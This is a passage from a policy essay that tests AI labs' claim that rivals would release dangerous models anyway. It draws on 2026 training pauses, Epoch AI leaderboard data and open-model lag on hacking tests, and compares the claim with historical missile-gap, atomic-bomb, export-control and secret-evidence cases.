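Smaller companies worry that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that if everyone froze development, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs that already have the most computing power and money.

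This is a serious objection to a joint freeze, but it doesn't explain why a company would pause alone. Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A joint freeze would keep it there. If Anthropic alone stopped for six weeks and the institute kept up its pace, Anthropic's lead over it would shrink to about four and a half months. A leading company may therefore give up very little by calling for everyone to slow down, but it gives up part of its lead if it slows down alone.

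### Were any of the pauses long and costly enough?

Mowshowitz said he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and significantly harmed itself by doing so. OpenAI's decisions are relevant to his broader accusation that labs use competition to excuse almost anything, though they can't show whether he is wrong about Anthropic.

| Decision | Length | What stopped | Reason given | Rivals meanwhile |
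|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022 | At least six months | Release | To use it for safety research | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | About four months | General release | Safeguards were not ready | Caught up somewhat, by Amodei's estimate |
| Anthropic: summer 2026 | Several weeks | Riskier reinforcement learning | An accident | OpenAI also paused some training |
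| OpenAI: August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some reinforcement learning | An accident and a published threshold | Anthropic also paused some training |
| OpenAI: September 2026 | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | An accident | Anthropic released a new model |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Release | Poor results in safety tests | Google and Anthropic released new models |
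| Anthropic: next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining | A higher standard of safety | Google had just released four models |

The three pauses that followed accidents do not pass Mowshowitz's test, because they were short and show only that a company will stop to fix problems. Among Anthropic's 2026 decisions, the Mythos delay comes closest on length and cost. But Mowshowitz set his test while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back, so he may have meant a pause in building models, and Anthropic only delayed selling one. The November delay did affect building, and Amodei says no accident prompted it. It falls short mainly because it lasted only six weeks and smaller-scale research continued. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

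Both companies held back when they could have used competition as an excuse to go ahead, so the charge that competition excuses everything is false if taken literally. The record better fits a narrower charge, that companies hold back only as long as they don't lose their place at the frontier by doing so. None of the pauses of 2026 clearly lasted longer than the few months that Amodei says separate the American labs, and OpenAI kept selling Astra when it shelved the successor. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January 2027. If it then kept waiting after a competitor had overtaken it, the narrower charge would be wrong too.

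## Claims about rivals' progress and how far they can be checked

To find out whether Anthropic kept waiting after a competitor overtook it, someone would need to know when the competitor moved ahead. A company that says a rival would act anyway is claiming both that the rival has a capability, or soon will, and that the rival would release it. In spring 2026, a competitor could have said correctly that Anthropic had a Mythos-class model, but would have been wrong to expect it on general sale within weeks. Similarly, OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved it.

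### What a company can find out

Anyone can test a released model, so companies know about as much as the public does about what their rivals already sell. Computing power is harder to hide than an unreleased model, because somebody has to make, ship and house the chips. *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. Outsiders can use such figures to help estimate how large a model a rival could train, but not to find out what the rival is training or how well that is going.

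People can take more specific knowledge from one lab to another, as a researcher did in 2019 by bringing OpenAI's case for larger language models to DeepMind. A company may also hear about rivals from suppliers, investors and shared customers, while the public mostly has to wait for a leak. Governments can sometimes learn more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability by April 2026, two months before Anthropic's general release. Officials could tell one company how close another was, but the public would have to trust the briefed company's account of what they said.

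### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Those 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

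These figures count models rather than companies, so OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead when OpenAI released o1. They also count any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Scores can shift as Epoch AI adds tests and models. Epoch's analysis of these leads showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by 161.29 to 161.00, but a later Epoch table showed Fable 5 ahead by 162.48 to 161.71.

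Which lab leads also depends on the skill being measured. In September, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on how far AI can automate AI research, so the software ranking may be more relevant.

### Testing a three-month lead

Suppose the "significant lead" in Anthropic's promise to delay meant three months over the next developer. Epoch AI's later table lists 17 models that set a record between February 2024 and June 2026, with their scores and release dates. Counting Fable 5's lead as ending when OpenAI launched Astra in early September, the results are:

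| How the lead is measured | Models that led for at least three months |
|---|---|
| Until any newer model scored higher | 2 of 17 |
| Until another developer's model scored at least as high | 8 of 17 |
| Until another developer had a model within one point | 2 of 17 |

The second row is closest to what people usually mean by a lead over the next developer. All eight models in it were OpenAI's. Anthropic's three record-setting models stayed ahead of other developers for 40, 84 and 86 days, so a three-month rule would never have required Anthropic to wait, even if it had covered all models, not just "highly capable" ones. A two-month rule would have applied to two of the three. A six-month rule would have applied only to OpenAI's o3, which kept its lead for 216 days.

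Counting a rival as caught up when it is within one point shortens the measured leads so much because many of the scores were close. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 when it came out in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 eight weeks later. If that counts as a match, OpenAI's lead lasted eight weeks. Otherwise it lasted 18 weeks, until Opus 4.7 arrived in April. The 0.09-point gap is far smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is roughly two points either way.

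Before it can know any of this, a company has to decide whether to wait. If it knew only the record, in which 8 of the last 17 leaders went three months without another developer matching them, it would put its own chance of doing so at a little under half. That is far from the "clear evidence" Anthropic's policy requires before the duty to delay applies, so the company would need much better information about its rivals.

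Counting unreleased models could change the results again. Suppose the Mythos-class model Anthropic had in February 2026 would already have matched Fable 5's June score. Measured from February, Anthropic's lead would have lasted about six months, long enough to pass the test, and three of OpenAI's eight leads would have fallen below three months. But OpenAI was also working with Astra internally before September, and counting from when it first had that model would shorten Anthropic's lead. Each company knows when its own models reached a given level, but an accurate test would need both companies' dates.

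### How far behind the open models are

For some dangers, the "someone worse" is a developer of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Such a developer can't monitor its users or withdraw a model once people have copies. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026.

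AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It also had models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, it then looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and compared their release dates.

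The lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, gives four answers:

| Test | Closed model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI's general index | Gemini 3 Pro, roughly | 7 |

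The first figure comes from yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The last comes from applying the same method to Epoch's scores, on which Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since AISI's study.

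AISI gives reasons for caution about its own figures. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. It also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a four-month lag, open models match the leaders of four months ago, but the progress made since then may be harder to copy.

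Later tests support that warning. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

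A company therefore has good evidence for expecting less protected models to follow its own, provided it allows several months for them to arrive. That delay weakens the argument for an immediate release, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. We also can't tell from the release dates how long open developers would have taken without a closed model to learn from. If they train their models partly on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, releasing the closed model helps them catch up, much as publishing OpenAI's code helped people copy GPT-2.

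### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States greatly overestimated the progress of its rival the Soviet Union in building missiles. The Soviets tested the R-7, an intercontinental missile, in August 1957 and used a version of it in October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958, the agencies judged that Soviet industry could produce a force of 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

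The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap, partly because photographs from secret U-2 spy flights had not shown a large missile force, but for most of this period he could not say so without revealing the flights.

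The agencies still disagreed in June 1961. Their main estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, thought there were about 120, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought there were only a few. By September, the agencies had used satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the number of R-7s actually deployed at about four. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, so it was ahead.

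The forecasters were right that the Soviets could build an intercontinental missile. But the R-7 was enormous, took hours to fuel and needed a huge, exposed launch pad, so Soviet leaders deployed very few and waited for a better design. The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could do if it tried, and many Americans treated them as a prediction of what it would do. An AI company makes the same mistake if it concludes that a rival will release a model in March because the rival has enough chips to train it by then. Correcting the figures also didn't stop the American build-up. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though by then it had other reasons for wanting them.

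The comparison with Soviet missiles fails in two ways. A company that finishes a good model usually wants to sell it, so it has a stronger reason to deploy than the Soviets had with an awkward early missile, and rivals can test the model the day it goes on sale. Unreleased models, however, are harder to find than missiles. A satellite can photograph a launch pad or a data centre, but it can't show how capable the model inside the data centre is.

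### The German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb had better grounds at first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and it controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. The German army began a nuclear research programme that year.

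In 1942, the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. Work continued on a much smaller scale, mostly towards a reactor. In the same year, the United States began the Manhattan Project, its huge effort to build a bomb, without knowing that Germany, the rival it feared, had largely dropped out.

Late in 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, helped set up a mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies into Europe, seizing documents and questioning physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg's. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was not close to having a bomb. In April 1945, the mission found Heisenberg's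 last experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which scientists in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that James Chadwick, who led the project's British scientists, told him late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. By his account, security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

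Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He recalled that some of those who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

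Rotblat treated the claim about a rival as a condition for taking part and left when it turned out to be false, but the project continued for another reason, the war against Japan. That may have been a good reason, but it needed its own defence. An AI company that cites a particular rival could say in advance what it would do if that rival turned out to be years behind, and its employees could decide in advance what they would do.

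Rotblat's condition would be harder to meet in AI. The Allies feared one competitor, and when Germany gave up, nobody else was close to a bomb. If OpenAI abandoned frontier AI, Anthropic could still point to Google, xAI and several Chinese developers, all with public models that outsiders can test. The German case is a better guide to claims about secret projects, such as a government's unannounced attempt to build superintelligence. The Allies first got strong evidence about Germany by capturing its laboratories, more than two years after the German army had lost interest. AI companies can't capture each other's laboratories, but they could all admit the same outside evaluators and let them report how far apart the companies are.

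## How export and arms sales law tests the claim that others will supply

American exporters have long complained that the government stops them from selling goods that foreign competitors sell freely. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an exporter could ask the government to find "foreign availability", meaning that buyers could get comparable goods from foreign sources in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If the government agreed, it normally had to lift the control.

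### What a claimant has to prove

The detailed rules are in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, has to find four things before it can recommend in the exporter's favour:

1. The item is available in fact, because the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
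2. The source is outside US jurisdiction.
3. There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective.
4. Its quality is comparable in such things as function, performance and service life.

For China and other "controlled countries", supply from outside the United States counts as enough when it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add much to its military strength. A foreign company that makes only a few excellent machines does not satisfy this condition.

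The regulation gives dozens of examples of useful evidence, including sales receipts, shipping documents, a sample of the foreign product and an eyewitness report of it in operation. The bureau usually wants several kinds for each condition. Almost all the examples concern goods that already exist, and the closest to a forecast is a statement from a named company official that the company can and would sell an item it produces. An exporter's claim would fail if it showed only that a foreign competitor would probably develop the item next year.

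Anyone may ask the bureau at any time to remove a control. A company that has been refused a licence has 90 days to ask for that licence on grounds of foreign availability. The bureau then gathers its own evidence, including intelligence, and consults the Departments of Defense and State. The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months and must send the result for publication within five. The government therefore judges the exporter's claim, whereas under Anthropic's policy the company both makes and judges the claim that rivals' conduct makes its own marginal risk low.

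The president can keep a control in place on national security grounds despite a finding of foreign availability, but only for six months, or 18 months if negotiations are making progress. The government has to publish its reasons and the estimated economic cost, and negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the foreign supply. If the negotiations fail, the control ends. Similarly, under METR's 2023 template for AI companies, a company was expected to try everything else before it used its rivals as a reason to go ahead.

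The Secretary also will not approve a licence on these grounds if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. Otherwise a company could sell ten machines because foreign suppliers had sold ten, then ten more for the same reason, until the buyer had all it needed.

### The etching machines

In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, claimed in a petition that China could already make a type of machine that American companies needed a licence to sell there. The machines use plasma to etch circuits into silicon, and chips made with them go into radars and satellite communications as well as ordinary electronics. The trade publication Silicon Semiconductor reported that the petition followed years of discussion, and that SEMI had identified a Chinese manufacturer and supplied a detailed analysis.

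The Bureau of Industry and Security opened an assessment on 8 September. According to the bureau, the control covered machines designed to produce features of 65 nanometres or less with a specified degree of uniformity across the wafer. This technical definition made comparison easier because officials could check whether a Chinese machine met the same figures.

Commerce Department officials went to China to check whether machines covered by a US export control were already available there. They visited a company that made such machines and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made one (Federal Register, 2015). They also met other agencies and heard from exporters. On 9 February 2015, the department announced that the machines were available to China from a Chinese source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. Because the control implemented an international agreement, the Wassenaar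 Arrangement, the department also sent the State Department a proposal to have the agreement's members remove the control.

Few claims about competitors have been checked so thoroughly. But the notice gives no figures for how many machines China made or needed, so readers have to trust the Bureau of Industry and Security's judgement that it had enough. The case is also unusual, as the bureau's page about the programme lists only two notices, both from this assessment.

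A finding can also become outdated, and the regulation lets the bureau reopen one if conditions change. By 2023 the US government was much more worried about China's chip industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was revising broad controls on chipmaking equipment it had introduced the year before.

### What Congress kept in 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed nearly all of the 1979 Act. The new law, in the U.S. Code (2021), still requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items are plentiful enough to make a control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity". But the law does not specify who may claim that such items are available or how soon the Secretary must respond, and it does not require the government to lift the control if the claim succeeds.

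Congress kept the general idea in two other places. It declared that controls the United States imposes alone on widely available items are usually less effective and should be used only to protect specific American interests. For emerging technologies, officials must consider what foreign countries are developing and how well a control would limit the technology's spread.

Part 768 was still in force in June 2026 because the 2018 Act preserved existing regulations until someone changed them. It still cites the repealed Act as its authority, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. An exporter can use the procedure, but the deadlines and the duty to lift a control now rest on this old regulation.

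### Encryption

In the biggest dispute over foreign availability, which concerned encryption software, the government stopped applying the procedure. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated most of it as a weapon, because strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed exports of software with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 56-bit standard then used inside the United States had about 65,000 times as many.

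Software companies said that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. Their main evidence was a survey by the security firm Trusted Information Systems, which had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the firm had a brochure for each product but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The brochures alone revealed serious faults, such as a British product that accepted a key only one character long.

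The Council had no reason to think American security products were better on average. It described a reviewer with no training in cryptography who took less than two hours to open protected files made by four of eight popular American programs.

Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, told the Senate about a joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NSA specialists had examined 28 foreign products. *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* reported that their quality varied greatly and some gave less protection than advertised. The study also found few viable foreign competitors in general-purpose software with built-in encryption, such as word processors, but American makers of specialised security products faced competition from Britain,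 Germany and Israel.

The Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because most people use whatever comes with their ordinary software, which was mostly American. But the controls couldn't keep encryption from major powers, which built their own. Whether foreign supply made the controls pointless therefore depended on whose messages the government wanted to read. Few foreigners used encryption, but this was ambiguous evidence that the controls worked, since few Americans used it either.

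In November 1996 President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and exempted it from the foreign availability rules that would normally have applied there. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the government could not disclose the facts about foreign availability, or let courts review them, without endangering secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products in licensing decisions, but didn't have to. Part 768 still contains the exemption.

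The foreign encryption industry kept growing. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, including at least 167 that used strong encryption, and judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work. American restraint had also helped to create one foreign supplier. The report quotes an official advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that won half the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

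The government gradually gave way, and under a policy it announced in September 1999, companies could export encryption of any strength to private users in all but seven countries after a technical review. Yet the Bureau of Export Administration still maintained in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) that few countries could make highly sophisticated products and that the controls could therefore be very effective. That year the bureau reported refusing 20 of 1,749 licence applications. The government relaxed the controls without having to say publicly whether the exporters were right about their foreign competitors.

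### Arms sales

Arms export law gives the argument less weight. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2001 that the Arms Export Control Act, unlike the 1979 Act, did not require officials to consider foreign availability. Presidents have chosen to consider it anyway. The 1995 and 2014 arms transfer policies both included the availability of comparable systems from foreign suppliers among many criteria. President Trump issued a policy in 2018, and told officials in April 2025 to implement it again, under which the government promotes American companies' sales once it has decided that a transfer is in the national interest. The existence of a foreign supplier can therefore count in favour of a sale, but an exporter cannot force the government to approve the sale by proving that the supplier exists.

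The European Union's rules on arms exports, Common Position 2008/944, contain eight criteria, and none concerns whether another country would sell the weapons instead. A member state must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the weapons for internal repression, serious violations of the laws of war or aggression against another country. Governments may consider their own economic interests, but those interests must not affect how they apply the criteria.

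One reason for leaving out other suppliers is that the criteria concern what a state takes part in, much as Williams thought George should decide for himself whether to make chemical weapons. A practical reason is that if France and Italy could each approve a sale because the other would otherwise make it, neither would keep refusing.

The EU therefore has a rule to stop member states from quietly undercutting one another's refusals to license arms sales. Member states tell one another when they refuse a licence, and why. Suppose Sweden refuses to let a company sell rifles to a particular police force, and a Belgian company then applies to make essentially the same sale. Under the rule as adopted in 2008, if Sweden's refusal was less than three years old, Belgium would have to consult Sweden before approving the sale. If Belgium still approved it, Belgium would have to give Sweden a detailed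 explanation.

The rule is limited, because Belgium can still sell, the exchange is confidential and suppliers outside the EU are not bound by it. But it makes it harder to claim that another member will sell instead, because that member would have to explain the sale. AI companies could adopt something similar. A lab that held back a model on safety grounds would tell the others, and any lab about to release a model with the same dangerous ability would have to consult the first lab and explain its decision. Governments would probably need to run the scheme, because customers have already sued several AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

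### Nvidia's chips

The dispute over selling Nvidia's AI chips to China had all the elements of a foreign availability case, but it did not go through the formal procedure. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. The government relented that summer. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The foreign availability procedure, in Part 768, covers only controls imposed for national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had listed these chips under regional stability.

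Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that Chinese companies would supply whatever Nvidia could not, the same argument that Brokat's example had supported. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had spurred on local companies. But the fall in market share is weak evidence that the Chinese chips were comparable, since the controls had kept Nvidia's best products out of the market.

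Supporters of sales also pointed to CloudMatrix 384, a system from China's Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system and used about four times as much electricity. It needed 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, so each Huawei chip provided roughly a third as much computing power. Huawei's product therefore compares better with Nvidia's as a whole system than chip for chip, and it compares less well the more a buyer cares about electricity use.

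Opponents of sales focused on how many chips Huawei could make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By December, Bloomberg reported, White House officials expected Huawei to be able to make a few million in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would have only about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

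The question in Part 768 is whether China could meet its military needs without American chips, and none of these figures answers it. If the armed forces need only a modest number of chips to run existing models, 200,000 might be plenty, but if the danger is that China will train the world's most capable AI, a few million might not be enough. The two sides disagreed partly about the purpose of the control, which a count of Huawei's chips could not resolve.

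China's behaviour was ambiguous too. In August 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Part 768 lists a country's lack of interest in buying an item from the West as possible evidence that it has enough, but China may have been willing to accept a shortage to help its own chipmakers grow.

Dario Amodei was among the strongest critics of the sales, and in January 2026 he compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He accepts that others would build powerful AI if Anthropic did not, but rejects a similar argument from Nvidia. These positions are consistent if Chinese chipmakers are as far behind as McGuire believes, because that would make Nvidia's claim about its rivals false. But holding both positions commits Amodei to the view that such claims need evidence.

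### A model release under the same test

Suppose an AI company has a model that can break into computer networks with little human help. The company wants to release the model before the safeguards are ready, and says that a rival will offer the same ability anyway. A government testing centre has to decide whether to accept the claim, using conditions adapted from Part 768.

| Condition | Evidence that would satisfy it | What fits badly |
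|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | Customers can already use or download the rival's model | Most claims concern models that rivals have not yet released |
| Independent source | The rival built its model without the company's code or its models' answers | Labs learn from one another, and copying is hard to trace |
| Sufficient quantity | Attackers can use the rival's model as much as they need | A downloaded model can be copied without limit, while a rival can cut off users of an online one |
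| Comparable quality | Both models do about equally well on the same hacking tests, with similar safeguards | The result changes with the test |
| Restraint ineffective | The attackers the company fears would gain little from its model | Skilled attackers and beginners differ in what they need |

The claim would fail the first condition because the rival has not released anything. That seems harsh if the release really is a week away. The centre could accept a forecast if the company named the rival and the release date, and agreed to withdraw its own model if the rival had not released one by then. Withdrawal would work only for a model that people use online.

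Comparing the quality of AI models would be harder than comparing etching machines, which could be checked against a 65-nanometre limit. The result would depend on the test, as it did for the open model GLM-5.2. A company would choose the test on which its rival did best, so the centre should choose the tests before it knows the results.

The comparison would have to include safeguards. Under Part 768, comparable quality includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, which here is to keep dangerous help from attackers. A rival's model that refuses most requests to break into networks would therefore not justify releasing one that carries them out. This would rule out the common shortcut of citing a rival model's abilities while ignoring its safeguards.

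The last condition raises the question that divided the two sides over encryption. A hostile government may be able to build its own hacking model, so withholding one would achieve little. But a criminal with no expertise will use whatever is easy to find. The company's claim could therefore be true for hostile governments but false for such criminals, and the centre would have to know which of them the safeguards were meant to stop.

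The second condition departs most from Part 768, which counts a source as foreign as long as it is outside US jurisdiction. Claimants are supposed to say how far the foreign item relies on American technology, but such reliance doesn't automatically defeat the claim. For AI, it sometimes should defeat the claim. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it could have met the conditions on availability and quality by pointing to the Brown students' copy, which OpenAI's own work had helped them build.

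A release can create the supply used to justify it. The National Research Council saw this danger in encryption software, where a single exported copy could be "the seed for an unlimited number of reproductions". Part 768's rule against eroding a control one sale at a time suggests ignoring any supply that would exist only because of the applicant's own release.

Suppose the rival would need ten months to match the model on its own, but only four if it could learn from the released version. Waiting to release the model would give defenders ten months to repair their systems before the rival's model appears, even though the company might truthfully say that the rival would catch up four months after a release. Restraint can also help a rival, as it helped Brokat. If customers the company turned away gave the rival enough money to finish two months sooner, defenders would still have eight months.

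## How states hold secret reasons to account

A testing centre judging an AI company's claim about a rival would need evidence that neither company wanted to publish. Governments have long had the same problem with their own decisions. President Clinton may have been right that the facts about foreign encryption had to stay secret, even from the courts. But officials who decide what outsiders may see control the evidence used to judge them, and they are tempted to release only the parts that help their case.

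In his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that citizens can't judge a policy they know nothing about, yet some policies they would approve of work only in secret. His answer was that a government may keep the details of a policy secret if the public can debate whether to allow the secrecy. The government can disclose that the policy exists and give the general grounds for it while withholding the particulars. For example, police who patrol a motorway in unmarked cars can't identify the cars, but they can announce that they use them, and voters can debate the practice.

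Voters can then debate the published grounds, but they can't tell whether officials are keeping to them. Someone else has to see the evidence, and governments have tried four ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed court hearings | Judges and security-cleared advocates | While the decision is in force | Overturn it if it is unlawful |
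| A standing overseer | Officials with security clearance who are independent of the agency | While the policy is running | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| A later inquiry | A panel the government appoints | Months or years afterwards | Publish findings |
| Eventual disclosure | Anyone | Often decades afterwards | Criticise, or try to reopen the case |

### Judges and cleared advocates

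British courts used to deal with secret evidence mainly by excluding it. If a judge agreed that releasing a document would harm national security, neither side could rely on it. This rule treated both sides equally but could keep the most important facts from the judge. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hear secret evidence in ordinary claims for damages unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

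The Act lets senior courts use a closed material procedure. The judge and a security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, see the secret evidence, but the other party and its own lawyers do not. The special advocate represents that party in the closed hearings and can argue for more of the evidence to be disclosed. The judge then writes a public judgment and, where necessary, a closed one.

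Critics object above all that special advocates cannot take instructions on what they have seen. Once they have read the evidence, they need permission to consult the party again (UK Government, *Closed material procedure*, 2024). Suppose a secret report places a man at a terrorist meeting in Leeds on 4 May. He may have hospital records showing that he had an operation that day, but he doesn't know that the date matters and the advocate can't ask him.

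In 2024 the government agreed to simplify how advocates ask for permission, though officials would still check every message. It refused to let advocates take part in settlement talks because, it said, such talks rarely deal with the secret evidence.

Thirty-three special advocates described these problems to an official review. Between them they had worked on every case under the Act, and apart from the judges, they were the only people outside government who had seen the procedure in use. One of them wrote in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) that the government took more than two weeks to clear their submission for publication and objected to their discussing the procedure more widely. The government's own submission was still unpublished that December, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

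The government said the choice was "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". While Parliament was considering the bill, one of its committees said ministers had not shown that a significant and growing number of cases could be decided only with the procedure. It also complained that ministers had refused to let some special advocates see the examples the government relied on.

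Sir Duncan Ouseley, the retired judge who carried out the review, came closer to the government's view. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), he concluded that nearly all the cases that used the procedure would otherwise have collapsed or settled. But he found no damages claim that the government had defended to trial, although defending such claims was one of the main reasons for the Act. Many of the claims had settled on confidential terms. Ouseley thought these settlements were probably better informed than they would have been without the procedure, but accepted that nobody could know what would have happened without it.

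### Arms for Saudi Arabia

The best-known test of the procedure concerned British arms exports. From 2015, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia bombed Houthi rebels in Yemen, and many of the strikes killed civilians. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, asked the courts to stop ministers from licensing more weapons. Britain had adopted the EU's "clear risk" rule about serious violations of the laws of war, and CAAT relied on it.

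The campaigners lost in the High Court in 2017. The judges accepted that the public evidence of serious violations was substantial, but said it was only part of the evidence. According to The Independent, the secret evidence included reports on Saudi jets' operations, high-resolution images and British intelligence assessments of bomb damage. The campaigners' lawyers could not see much of it.

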